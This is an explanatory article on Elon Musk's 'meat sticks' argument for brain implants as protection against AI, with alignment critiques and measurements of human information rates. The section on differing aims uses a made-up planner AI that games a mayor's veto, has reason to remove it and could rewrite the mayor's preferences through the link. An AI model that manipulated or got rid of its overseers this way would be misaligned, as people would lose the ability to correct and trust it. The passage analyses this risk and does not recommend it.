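# Elon Musk's "meat sticks" argument: slow human output and merging with AI

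## What Musk said in 2017 and how the argument runs

The "meat sticks" argument is Elon Musk's case for connecting human brains to computers as a protection against artificial intelligence (AI). Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, made it in April 2017. He said people get information out of their heads very slowly, by talking or by tapping at screens with their fingers, the "meat sticks" of the name. He argued that a brain implant could be far faster, and that a fast enough connection could let people merge with AI instead of facing it as a separate and perhaps hostile power. Neuralink exists to build the implant. Musk founded the company in 2016, according to the journalist Ashlee Vance in *The Merge*.

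The argument contains three claims: that human output is slow, that an implant can speed it up, and that faster output would make AI safer. The first could be true without the others.

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely, so picking one of eight equally likely options conveys three bits. Musk uses "bandwidth" to mean a rate in bits per second. A person's output bandwidth is the rate at which they can convey information to a machine or another person, and their input bandwidth is the rate at which they can take it in. A brain-computer interface, or BCI, is a device that reads signals from the brain, or stimulates it, so that brain and computer can exchange information.

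The main source is *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, an illustrated post by Tim Urban on the blog Wait But Why. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don't Believe It* puts its length at 36,400 words. Urban had already written long pieces on Tesla and SpaceX at Musk's invitation. This one had Musk's blessing and the cooperation of Neuralink's researchers, as The Question Concerning Technology (2017), a blog hostile to the piece, points out. Urban met the whole founding team and talked with Musk at length. His post is a good record of what Musk wanted to get across, but it is friendly to Musk, and Urban chose and trimmed the quotes from their conversations.

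### The two passages

The phrase "meat sticks" appears in Part 5 of the post, where Musk argues that people are already cyborgs because they carry phones and computers everywhere and feel the loss when they leave them behind. "You're already digitally superhuman," he tells Urban. But he says the connection between people and their devices "necks down to this tiny straw". Output in particular is "like poking things with your meat sticks", or like using words, spoken or tapped out. Musk says output has even got worse, since people used to type with ten fingers and now mostly type with two thumbs. He says a direct neural interface should improve on this by "many orders of magnitude" (factors of ten).

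Around this passage, Musk is talking about communication in general, not dangerous AI. He describes language as lossy compression. The speaker's brain compresses a concept into a few words, the listener's brain decompresses them, and much of the concept is lost. Two people with implants, he says, could skip the compression. His example is a bouquet of flowers, which a person can picture clearly in an instant but would need many words to describe even roughly.

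That comes in Part 6, where Urban asks what the bandwidth is for. Musk again complains about typing with thumbs on a phone, then says that with too little bandwidth a person's integration with AI would be "very weak". The AI would "go by itself, because it's too slow to talk to". He argues that the more separate the AI is, the more it is "other", and "the more likely it is to turn on us".

Short retellings tend to combine the two passages into the claim that, because fingers are slow, AI will turn on people unless they get implants. This is close to Musk's view but leaves some of it out. He said "particularly" output, so he thought the link was too narrow in both directions, though worse for output. He also counted speech as slow, so talking to a computer instead of typing would not solve the problem as he saw it. The joke and the safety claim come from separate extracts. Even within the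 Part 6 extract, Urban placed an ellipsis between the complaint about thumbs and the sentence about weak integration, so the step between them may have been longer in conversation than it is on the page.

### Earlier versions, and the phrase itself

Musk had made most of this argument before April 2017. At Recode's Code Conference on 1 June 2016 (the date given in *Code Conference (2016)* on Musk Wiki, a fan-made archive of interviews), he proposed an "AI layer" above the cortex that would work symbiotically with the rest of the person, and described people as "particularly output bound", as Digital Trends reported. The danger he described there was fairly mild: people without a fast neural interface would become house cats to a much cleverer AI, according to South China Morning Post's *Elon Musk calls for brain computers to avoid becoming pets to AI*. In September 2016 he told the start-up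 incubator Y Combinator that "we're currently bandwidth limited". According to Musk Wiki's *Human–AI symbiosis*, he added that efforts to spread AI widely needed to go together with a fast interface to the cortex.

At the World Government Summit in Dubai on 13 February 2017, Musk said that merging with machines was "mostly about bandwidth" and, again, "particularly output", as quoted by Fortune (2017). He said computers communicate at a trillion bits per second, while a person typing on a phone manages about ten, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk*. *Cyborg Future?* quotes him as saying that an interface to the brain "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". The control problem is how people can keep control of an AI more capable than they are, and the usefulness problem is what people would still be good for. Urban's post seems to have added the reason bandwidth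 would matter for control, which is that a slow link leaves the AI separate, and a separate AI is more dangerous.

Musk seems to have used the phrase "meat sticks" only once. When he made the same argument to the podcaster Joe Rogan in 2018, he mentioned the straw and the thumbs again, but his complaint in Sonix's transcript of *Joe Rogan Experience #1169* is "You just can't communicate through fingers." In August 2024, he explained slow output to another podcaster, Lex Fridman, by comparing people to trees. The closest phrase to "meat sticks" comes later in that conversation, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, where Musk calls the human hand a "skeleton meat puppet" while discussing how to build robot hands.

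### The argument in five steps

Musk never laid the argument out in order. Assembled from both parts of the post, it goes like this:

1. People already form a single system with their phones and computers.
2. The narrowest point in that system is the link between person and device, above all on the output side.
3. A neural interface could widen the link by orders of magnitude.
4. Across a wide enough link, AI becomes part of the person.
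5. AI that is part of people is less likely to act against them, so the interface should arrive before AI far surpasses human intelligence.

Musk supports the first step with everyday experience. He says one person with a laptop can out-calculate an Empire State Building full of people with calculators, and a young person parted from a phone suffers something like "missing limb syndrome". Urban adds that people are cyborgs because of what they can do, and that it hardly matters whether those capabilities come from inside or outside the skull. A reader can accept all of this and still think of a phone as a tool. But the word "cyborg" makes the rest of the argument seem much less strange, because it presents the implant as an upgrade to something people already are.

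Step 3 is harder to assess because the post uses "bandwidth" in two senses. In Part 4, which covers the engineering, it means how many neurons a device can record at once. The record then was about 500, from a couple of hundred electrodes, and the Neuralink team said a million was the number that could really change the world. Urban cites work by Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording showing that the number had doubled about every 7.4 years. At that rate, it would reach a million around the end of this century. If it doubled every 18 months, the pace of computer chips, it would reach a million in 2034.

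All of these figures concern the device data rate, which is the amount of neural signal an implant picks up, not how much its user conveys. Urban partly acknowledges the difference when he writes that nobody knows how to "talk to neurons" on this scale, and that decoding millions of signals would take a big leap in machine learning. But the post mostly assumes that more electrodes will mean faster expression.

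Step 4 depends on an analogy with the brain. Musk treats the mind as two layers. The older limbic system produces urges and emotions such as hunger and fear, and the cortex reasons and plans. AI would be a third layer, a "digital tertiary layer", related to the cortex roughly as the cortex is to the limbic system. Urban describes what that might feel like. Just as people say "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry", someone whose AI layer solved a problem would say "I got it", and a disagreement with the AI would feel like inner conflict.

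Musk developed the analogy when he spoke to Rogan the following year. He said that the cortex is the smarter layer but works mostly "in service to the limbic system", and that he had never met anyone who wanted to get rid of either. He hopes that AI will likewise serve humans without breaking away, even though it is more intelligent. But the analogy gives no reason to think that the two layers cooperate because of bandwidth. They also evolved together in one body and live or die with it, and either fact might explain their cooperation just as well.

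The term "tertiary layer" also changes meaning. In Part 5 Musk applies it to the phone and laptop people already own, Urban then uses it for the implant, and by Part 6 it means the AI at the far end of the connection. An AI running on distant servers is harder to accept as part of a person than an implant is, and Urban had trouble with the idea himself. He writes that it "suddenly clicked" one night, but that he had lost it again by the next day. He ends up somewhere between believing it and taking Musk's word for it.

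The last step answers the fear that a small group of people monopolises AI and the fear that AI "goes rogue". Urban presents OpenAI, the research lab Musk had co-founded with Sam Altman, as the answer to the first and Neuralink as the answer to the second. The implant would also help prevent a monopoly, since Musk imagined "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" deciding the future together. In a later interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, he spoke of a "democratization of intelligence" that would keep governments and large corporations from being the only ones to possess it.

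Musk's argument assumes that superintelligent AI is coming, a premise he accepted reluctantly. In 2015 he told Urban that people should not build it at all, but by 2017 he had concluded that his warnings were having no effect. He thought this left people a choice between merging with it and being "like a house cat", and added that being a house cat would be a good outcome. The premise also explains his hurry. He had ruled out using genetics to improve people because they take twenty years to grow up, and he did not want superintelligence to get "too far" before a merged interface existed. He thought healthy people might be using one in eight to ten years.

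### Urban's doubt, and a graph

Urban told Musk that even with a whole-brain interface, a person would still think far more slowly than a computer, and asked whether the change would be big enough to make integration likely. Musk agreed about the speed but said more bandwidth "would make it better". It would not solve every problem, he said, but it was "directionally correct", and he asked why anyone would go in a different direction.

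This claim is much more modest than the one about AI turning on people, and it holds only if each increase in bandwidth makes people somewhat safer. Musk says that faster communication means more integration, which suggests gradual improvement, but he also says that integration at very low bandwidth is "kind of pointless", which suggests a threshold. If there is a threshold, an improvement that falls short of it may achieve very little, and even a large improvement might fall short. By the figures Musk gave in Dubai, if phone typing became a million times faster than its current ten bits per second, a computer at a trillion bits per second would still be a hundred thousand times faster.

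A graph in Part 5 puts thinking itself at 30 bits per second, based on estimates of the bandwidth of different parts of the nervous system that Moran Cerf, a neuroscientist and friend of Urban's, had collected. Urban mentions the number in a parenthesis, as evidence of how badly speech and typing lag behind thought. But if people think at 30 bits per second, even an implant that transmitted every thought perfectly would be only three times as fast as Musk's figure for typing on a phone, far short of "many orders of magnitude".

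Musk could answer with the bouquet example. A mental picture may contain far more information than whatever Cerf's figure for thinking measures, and an implant might one day send the picture itself. In that case, 30 bits per second is the wrong upper limit, and step 3 needs a different estimate of how much a person has to send.

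## Objections from 2017 to 2023: would a faster link work, and would it make AI safe?

Soon after Urban's post appeared, the journalist Antonio Regalado disputed Musk's timetable in MIT Technology Review. He wrote that healthy people would not be getting implants within eight to ten years, and he called such schedules "pure malarkey". For comparison, he cited NeuroPace, a company that started in 1997 to develop an implant that senses an epileptic seizure and stops it with a pulse of current. The implant won approval in 2013, sixteen years later, even though it treats a serious illness for which surgeons already operate on the brain. Implants for healthy people would need much stronger evidence of safety, because opening the skull always puts a life at risk. Regalado knew of only one healthy person who had received a brain implant, a scientist who experimented on himself and suffered life-threatening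 complications.

He also complained that Musk had not explained how the device would work. In 2017 the record for typing by brain signal was eight words a minute, much slower than typing with two thumbs. The team that set it, which included Krishna Shenoy of Stanford, had needed a decade of work and electrodes inside the brains of paralysed volunteers. The method worked because neurons in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement, fire in patterns that reveal which way a person means to move. A few dozen of these neurons are enough to steer a cursor. Musk's bouquet of flowers is not a movement, so it is unclear how this method would capture it.

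Regalado conceded that a partial signal can achieve a lot if software completes it. A paralysed person can type the start of a word and have the computer finish it, or choose a target and have the computer work out how a robot arm should reach it. This may be the most realistic route to faster expression, but it is a problem for Musk's argument, because when software predicts most of a sentence, the words come out faster without the person conveying more information.

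### Is the link really the narrow point?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had questioned the value of a faster link before Neuralink existed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he pointed out that the eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and that the brain has a large amount of specialised machinery to interpret them. He argued that more data would do little for thinking unless the rest of the brain improved to match. Upgrading nearly all of the brain would amount to building an artificial intelligence, which would make brain surgery unnecessary.

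Bostrom was also sceptical about sending thoughts directly from one brain to another. According to *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, his reason was that each brain represents concepts in its own way. Two people with implants would therefore need something to translate between them, and translation could bring back some of the loss Musk hoped to avoid.

Most of this concerns input, while Musk's main complaint was about output, but the same doubt applies there. *Wiring the Brain for AI*, an item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, observes that many people "can touch-type faster than they can organize their thoughts". Jones, in *Silicon Telepathy*, a post on the London Review of Books blog, objected that Musk's reasoning works only if smooth communication is the sole purpose of language. Musk assumes that a thought is complete before it is put into words, but people often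 find out what they think by trying to say it.

People sometimes know exactly what they mean and can't find the words, so Musk has a point. A faster channel could help them a great deal in conveying a face or a melody. It would probably help less with a judgement about whether a plan is wise, because working out the judgement takes longer than stating it. Someone trying to keep control of an AI would mostly be sending judgements.

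### From "turn on us" to "left behind"

Musk kept making the argument while critics challenged it, but the danger he described changed. In 2018 he told Axios that humans had pushed gorillas and chimpanzees into small habitats by becoming smarter than them, and that AI might do the same to humans. He thought the implant was "on the order of a decade" away, which moved his predicted date to about 2028.

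When Neuralink presented its technology in July 2019, Musk said, "Even under a benign AI, we will be left behind." He said a fast interface would give people "the option to go along for the ride". The Economist's *Elon Musk wants to link brains directly to machines* reported the same message, that people must enter a symbiosis with AI or fall behind. On a later visit to Joe Rogan's podcast, he talked about human conversation instead, and Jones quotes him predicting that people would soon speak only "for sentimental reasons".

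Neuralink's stated priorities became more medical. After releasing a video of a monkey playing Pong through an implant, the company wrote that its first goal was to give people with paralysis "their digital freedom back", according to Stanford's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse*. However, Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) described medicine as a stepping stone for Musk to merging with AI.

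The 2019 wording makes the argument easier to defend but much weaker. If the AI is benign, people no longer need an implant to stop it turning on them. They might still want one to keep up, which could be a good reason to build it, but that wouldn't support the original claim that closeness makes AI less dangerous.

### Different aims on a perfect link

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, have mostly been unimpressed by that claim. Their main objection is that nobody has explained what merging is. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav looked for an explanation of how merging would make AI safe and found no clear account. Niplav concluded that most proposals amount to faster interaction. A person with a keyboard can already give an AI feedback or inspect its workings, and an implant would let them do so faster.

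A faster link would not address the danger that worries the computer scientist Stuart Russell, author of *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell argues that the usual way of designing AI is a mistake, as Wladawsky-Berger (2022) reports. People write down an objective for the machine to pursue, so the result is good only if they have written it "completely and correctly". A more intelligent machine is more likely to achieve its objective, even if the objective is bad.

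A made-up case shows what a link can and cannot change. Suppose a mayor and a planning AI are linked so that each has instant access to everything the other knows. The mayor wants the town to be a good place to live, but the AI's only objective is to maximise the output of the town's factory. The mayor can veto any plan and will reject any that is worse than doing nothing.

| Plan | Score for the planner | Score for the mayor |
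|---|---|---|
| Build over the park | 10 | 2 |
| Run night shifts | 7 | 5 |
| Modernise the machines | 6 | 8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 4 |

The planner can tell that the mayor would veto building over the park, so it proposes night shifts, the highest-output plan the mayor will accept. The mayor would have been happier with new machines. The link has not brought their aims closer. It may even have hurt the mayor, because without it the planner would have had to guess what the mayor would tolerate and might have proposed the machines to be safe.

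The mayor also has access to the planner's thinking, and with only four options could spot the better plan and insist on it. With a million options, at ten seconds each, the mayor would need almost four months without sleep to consider them all. If the planner thinks a thousand times faster than a person, it can do the equivalent of nearly three hours' thinking in each of those ten seconds. So in practice the mayor will choose from the planner's shortlist, however quickly it arrives.

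A planner whose only goal is output also has a reason to get rid of the veto, which lowers its score by three points, the difference between the park and the night shifts. niplav argues more generally that an AI with different goals from its human partner will tend to remove that partner if they can interfere with it, because the interference keeps it from doing as well as it could.

If the link can write to the brain as well as read it, the planner may not need to remove anyone. It could raise the mayor's opinion of the park plan from 2 to 5. The mayor would then approve the plan, and the approval would feel like the mayor's own. This is a serious problem for step 4 of Musk's argument. Urban's sign of a successful merger was that the AI's ideas would feel like one's own, but a person under the AI's control might feel the same way.

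A simple remedy in this toy case is to make the planner's objective the sum of both scores. It would then choose the new machines, which total 14 points, against 12 for either the park or the night shifts. But it would make the same choice over a slow connection, provided it knew what the mayor valued. A fast link could help the planner learn those values, but it could not make them part of the planner's objective.

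Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI risk, made the same objection in a comment quoted beneath niplav's post. He wrote that creating a safe AI through a brain-computer interface "basically requires having aligned AGI to link with, and so is superfluous". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.) In other words, someone would have to work out how to make AI safe before the merger could be safe, so the merger isn't needed to solve that problem.

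### Competition and mind control

Even a well-behaved partnership might not last. Once an AI is more capable than the person using it, the person limits what the pair can do, and niplav expects AI systems without a human part to outcompete those with one. As an example of how the human role could shrink, a researcher interviewed by Penn described a surgeon who might tell a machine, "There's the tumor, take it out," and leave it to move the scalpel. The researcher doubted that the alternative, running everything through people, would work, because "humans aren't very good at high bandwidth input/output".

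Comments beneath niplav's post quote an older survey of responses to AI risk, by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, which cites Hugo de Garis's blunter argument that the biological part of a human-machine hybrid would be insignificant next to the electronic part. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who supports connecting brains to computers, thought it would let people keep pace with AI for only a couple more decades. Those decades might be worth a lot if people spent them making AI safe. Governments could also require a human in every important decision, but then the protection would come from the law rather than the brain link, and the law could also protect people who use keyboards.

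The risk of manipulation depends on whether the implant only reads signals from the brain or also sends signals into it. People have long experience of being lied to in words, but the brain, as niplav understands it, did not evolve to withstand an attack on its neurons. A device that only reads signals would avoid most of this danger, though an AI could still use what it learned about a person to choose persuasive things to show them. Musk, however, wants a device that does both, and the danger would not come only from AI. In a talk abstract, *AI and the Future of the Mind*, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that without legal safeguards companies could sell people's thoughts, and that dictatorships would have "the ultimate mind control device". These worries are about future implants. The researcher at Penn said that the risk for now was surgery and its complications, "not that it reprograms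 you".

### Buterin's better version

The most careful defence of merging from this period is *My techno-optimism* (2023) by Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Fortune (2023) reported that it was a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin expects that someone will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, unless a world government is powerful enough to stop every small group that tries. He doubts that any "combination of humans using tools with their hands" could compete with such an AI, which is very close to Musk's meat sticks complaint. He proposes starting with brain-computer interfaces, which he says could cut the communication loop between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds.

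But unlike Musk's, his case that this could be safer doesn't rely on the AI feeling like part of the person. He argues that if people give feedback at each step of a decision, they will have less incentive to hand the high-level planning to the AI, and the AI will be less likely to do something disastrous on its own. This kind of feedback already works without an implant. His everyday example is an image editor in which the artist and the AI take turns improving a draft. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also runs a podcast, that getting a specific picture out of an AI often takes twenty rounds of feedback.

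If, as Buterin assumes, someone is going to build an independent AI anyway, people who check every step an AI takes will have to compete with one that runs without those checks. Millisecond messages don't help much when a person needs ten seconds to think. And a thousand times human speed may be a low estimate. Scott Phoenix, the founder of the AI start-up Vicarious, asked readers of NZ Herald to imagine a mind that could think for 60,000 years in every second, which would make a one-millisecond delay equivalent to 60 years.

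Later stages of Buterin's roadmap, however, go beyond the interface to improving the brain through biology and eventually uploading minds to computers. If that worked, the human part might no longer be slow, but it raises the question of whether the person would still be there.

Schneider has raised this question against Musk by name. In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*, she asks what has to stay the same for someone to remain the same person. Many enthusiasts for uploading say it is the pattern of information in the brain. Schneider answers with Robert Sawyer's science-fiction novel *Mindscan*, in which a dying man has his mind copied into an android. After the scan, he is still himself and still dying. The android has his pattern too, but they can't both be him, so having the same pattern isn't enough. One could add that the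 person must follow a continuous path through space and time, but then uploading would create a replacement and the original would die.

She has put this more strongly elsewhere, warning that a merger could amount to "suicide for the human mind" (The Next Web, 2019), although she accepts that chips could supplement the brain without that result. Her objection has little force against a device that helps someone type, but it matters much more for the radical changes that might let people keep up with a superintelligence. This is a problem for defenders of merging, because changes that people could more easily survive are less likely to be enough.

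### Spreading the power, and moving in the right direction

Musk's other answer was to give the technology to everyone. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* quotes him telling Y Combinator in 2016 that if anyone who wants a link can have one, there is no "evil dictator AI because we are the AI collectively". This answers the fear of monopoly better than the fear of AI with the wrong goals, because linking a billion people to badly designed AIs would not fix the design.

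It also assumes that power would stay spread out. Buterin sympathises with the idea of many competing AIs but worries that the balance would be unstable. If all of them grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same, but if an AI's percentage growth rate rises as it becomes more capable, a small lead gets bigger. For example, suppose two AIs start at 1.1 and 1.0, and each grows at a rate equal to the square of its current size. When the second reaches 10, the first reaches 110, so a 10 per cent lead has become elevenfold. Nobody knows whether AI will grow like this, but giving everyone an implant would not prevent it.

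Musk replied to Urban that more bandwidth is at least "directionally correct". niplav points out that if implants make people twice as good at supervising AI, the benefit disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. The people making AI more powerful could also use implants, so work on safety and capability could both speed up. A faster link helps only if it does more for safety than for capability, and Musk never explained why it would.

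A forum post called *We have to Upgrade* defends improving people on different grounds. It argues that even an AI that obeyed human wishes perfectly would give awful people far more power to do awful things, so it calls for making humans wiser as well as more capable. This is a fair worry about relying on alignment alone, but a faster link would not obviously make anyone wiser.

Brain-computer interfaces may still help with AI safety in smaller ways. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* reports that researchers considered training AI on brain recordings labelled with people's values and traits, and using the technology to help alignment researchers work together. In the first proposal, implants would collect data that might help an AI learn what people want, without anyone having to merge with AI. After collecting the arguments, niplav still preferred other kinds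 of safety research but raised the estimated value of work on these interfaces by a factor of about 1.5.

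## How fast people can express themselves: measurements and the dispute since 2024

Musk and his early critics had very little data on how fast people's output is when they argued about speeding it up. In December 2024, the journal Neuron published *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology. They collected measurements from most of a century and concluded that people perceive, think and act at about ten bits per second. They estimate that the senses gather about a billion bits per second, a hundred million times as much. Most of the article is about why the brain uses so little of this information, and one short section is about Musk.

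### Counting the bits

Their method starts from how predictable a person is. If an observer can guess what someone will do in the next second, the action conveys little information. If many actions are about equally likely, it conveys a lot. The measure of this uncertainty is called entropy. For possible actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A choice between two equally likely keys has an entropy of one bit. If one key is nine times as likely as the other, the entropy is 0.47 bits, because an observer will usually guess right.

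An observer could describe any action in endless detail, and the finer the description, the higher the entropy. Zheng and Meister avoid this problem by considering people who have a definite task. In typing, it matters which key someone strikes, but not whether the stroke takes 91 or 92 milliseconds. They write the task-relevant information rate as H(A) − H(A|C), where A is what the person does in a second and C is the task and everything that has happened so far. H(A|C) is the uncertainty about A that remains for an observer who knows C. It is zero for a typist who copies a manuscript without mistakes, since anyone holding the manuscript knows which key comes next. The typist's rate is then the entropy of the text.

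An advanced typist manages 120 words per minute, or two words per second. If 27 keys were equally likely, each keystroke would be worth almost five bits, but English is much more predictable than that. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that it carries only about one bit per character. So the sum is

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

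Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. To explain the result, Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Picking one of those 1,000 strings takes about ten bits.

The same sum for speech, at the 160 words per minute recommended for narrating lessons, gives 13 bits per second. These are some of Zheng and Meister's other estimates:

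| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top rank | about 7 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Fast aiming movements in a laboratory | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Speech, from words per minute | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
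| Reading | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects at a glance | 30–50 |
| Speech, from recordings in 17 languages | 39 |

The two figures for speech differ threefold. The higher one, 39 bits per second, comes from researchers who multiplied how fast people talk by how much information their speech contains. Zheng and Meister point out that this leaves in much of the redundancy of language, so words a listener could have guessed still count for a good deal. Shannon's estimate of one bit per character removes far more of that redundancy. At the narrator's speed, 39 bits per second would require nearly three bits per character. The difference therefore seems to come mostly from the method of counting information, though ordinary talkers may also be faster than narrators.

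The figure for reading looks high too. Zheng and Meister get it from eye movements. The eye rests on a spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in seven to nine letters, which would mean reading 336 to 540 words per minute. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a review of language in people and machines, puts the usual speed for non-fiction at 238 words per minute, or about 20 bits per second. The figure for recognising objects rests on a 1956 experiment in which people saw sixteen drawings for half a second and most could name two. If each drawing could show any of 1,000 common things, two names carry 20 bits. Dividing by half a second gives 40 bits per second, but this leaves out the time taken to name the drawings.

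Zheng and Meister say that their estimates are probably good to within a factor of two. That uncertainty matters little for the gap they are trying to explain, which is a factor of a hundred million. It matters more for Musk's argument, because going from 10 bits per second to 40 would be a noticeable improvement, like typing four times as fast. But it would still be far short of the "many orders of magnitude" that Musk promised.

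### "The Musk illusion"

Musk could accept all the figures for typing and speech, since he complains that fingers and mouths are slow. In a section called "The Musk illusion", Zheng and Meister reply that the thoughts people type and speak are formed just as slowly.

Zheng and Meister compare the feeling of a rich inner life with a visual illusion. A whole scene seems sharp and colourful, but someone who stares at one letter on a page can read only a few letters on either side. The rest seems sharp because people find detail wherever they look. In the same way, they argue, a person could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so all of them seem to be there at once, even though they come one at a time.

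They therefore predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits per second, with or without an implant. "Musk could just use a telephone," they write, because engineers designed it to carry speech, which already matches the speed of thought. Scientific American likewise concluded that Musk would probably be disappointed if he succeeded in building the interface. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel also argues, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported*, that people take in and put out information at around talking speed whatever the medium, which would make telepathy with machines "a rather useless product".

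Zheng and Meister infer the speed of thought from behaviour. The rates in the table all come from what people did with their hands, mouths or eyes, and people could think faster than their bodies can act. To support the inference, Zheng and Meister need a case where the body hardly limits the rate.

Their best one is blindfolded cube-solving. The competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded from memory. In one record of 12.78 seconds, the inspection took about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. That is about the same rate as for typing, even though the hands have little to do during the inspection. Competitors also tend to spend about half their time looking and half turning, whereas the looking should take much less time if hands were the bottleneck.

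The need to remember the cube may slow the inspection down. To test this, Zheng and Meister look at memory contests, where people have to hold on to information for much longer. One champion memorised the order of a shuffled deck in 12.74 seconds, but did not start recalling it until five minutes after the deck first appeared. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the rate was 17.7 bits per second. The record for binary digits is 1,467 in five minutes, or about five bits per second. Holding the information for minutes instead of seconds therefore does not change the rate much.

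These contests are good evidence that slow fingers are not the whole problem, but they measure how fast people can take in and store an arbitrary pattern, whereas Musk wants to send out thoughts people already have. Zheng and Meister come closest to testing that with the game of Twenty Questions. Twenty yes/no answers can pick out one thing from about a million, and the thinker needs a few seconds to choose it, so they put the speed of imagination at ten bits per second or less. But this estimate counts only which thing the player chose and leaves out any details they imagined, such as yellow tulips in a chipped jug when the answer is "a bouquet".

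Zheng and Meister would doubt that the picture contains as much detail as the player feels it does. They find little evidence for photographic memory, and they consider an artist who draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. Even if the artist drew 1,000 buildings and gave each the right one of 1,000 styles, that would be 10,000 bits from a 45-minute flight, or about four bits per second. A 1970 report described someone who seemed to remember patterns of 10,000 dots after studying them for two minutes, which is over 80 bits per second, but no supporting reports have followed. This makes it less likely that people carry detailed pictures in their heads, but it doesn't settle how much detail there is in an imagined picture, such as Musk's bouquet.

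### Musk's own numbers

Musk told Urban that people's output had slowed since they switched from typing with ten fingers to typing with two thumbs. Two large online tests can be compared to check this, because they used the same procedure and drew on the same collection of English sentences. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) reports an average of about 52 words per minute among 168,000 volunteers at keyboards. *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of 36 among 37,370 volunteers on phones and other mobile devices. About three-quarters of them used two thumbs, and those who did averaged 38, according to Aalto University's *Smartphone typing speeds catching up with keyboards*.

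Musk was right that people type more slowly on phones than on keyboards, but the difference is small. By Zheng and Meister's calculation, the averages are 4.3 bits per second on a keyboard and 3.0 on a phone. In Dubai, Musk put phone typing at ten bits per second, which is about three times too high. Even the measured speeds may be too high for the general public, because the volunteers were mostly young people who had chosen to take a typing test. They were also copying sentences, so they didn't have to think of what to write.

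Zheng and Meister's typist, at 120 words per minute, is also unusually fast compared with the volunteers. Only the fastest tenth of the keyboard group exceeded about 78 words per minute. People can reach roughly ten bits per second with practice, but most type at less than half that rate, so a better interface could help. An implant that brought the average phone user up to ten bits per second would more than triple their speed, though dictation would also more than triple it.

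Palin and colleagues found that people who used autocorrect tended to type faster, but people who used word prediction, which offers to finish their words, tended to type more slowly. Slow typists may turn to prediction for help, or stopping to read the suggestions may slow people down.

In 2024 Musk gave a much lower number, saying on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people's output is "less than one bit per second over the course of a day". He reasoned that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens in a day. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that language models process. Musk counted each token as one bit, although by Shannon's estimate a five-letter word carries about five bits.

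A better sum starts from how much people talk. Pfeifer and Mehl (2026), in *Sliding Into Silence?*, used 22 studies from 2005 to 2019, in which about 2,200 people, mostly in the United States, had worn recorders for other reasons. Matthias Mehl gave the daily average as about 12,700 words in an interview with Rajalakshmi (2026), in *Are we talking less?*. That makes

12,700 words × 5 characters × 1 bit ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 0.73 bits per second

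Musk's claim is therefore only just correct for speech. Someone who also spent about two hours typing 4,600 words on a phone would exceed one bit per second. If speech carries as much information as the 17-language figure implies, talking alone would average about two bits per second.

A daily average can't show how fast people are able to communicate. At 160 words per minute, 12,700 words take about 80 minutes. The average falls from 13 bits per second to 0.73 because it includes the other twenty-two and a half hours, when the person is asleep, listening or quiet. If an implant let them talk ten times as fast and they had the same things to say, they would finish in eight minutes and their daily average would still be 0.73. The number of words people speak per day has in fact been falling by 338 each year, although they talk as fast as before. Mehl attributes the fall partly to lost chats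 with cashiers and neighbours.

In the same conversation, Musk made a concession that weakens his argument more than the arithmetic does. He said that having to compress an idea into a few words may be helpful, because it forces people to work out what is essential. If they could send more, he expected them to become "far more verbose", much as phone apps have grown to fill the available memory. If he is right, some of the extra bandwidth would go to unnecessary words.

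### Fast bodies and slow decisions

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Pruszynski published a reply to Zheng and Meister in 2025. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, they accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thinking, but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system. Sauerbrei had already told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He called Zheng and Meister's argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

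Matt Angle of Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, estimates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that describing the body's posture takes about 465 bits per second. The calculation uses 14 major joints, each with ten possible positions, sampled ten times a second. The figure is probably too high because it treats every combination of positions as equally likely, even though joints move together and an arm's current position is a good guide to where it will be a tenth of a second later.

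Whatever the true figure is, it gives Musk's argument little support. The corrections that keep a person upright could be very useful for controlling a robot body, but the person isn't trying to communicate them to an AI.

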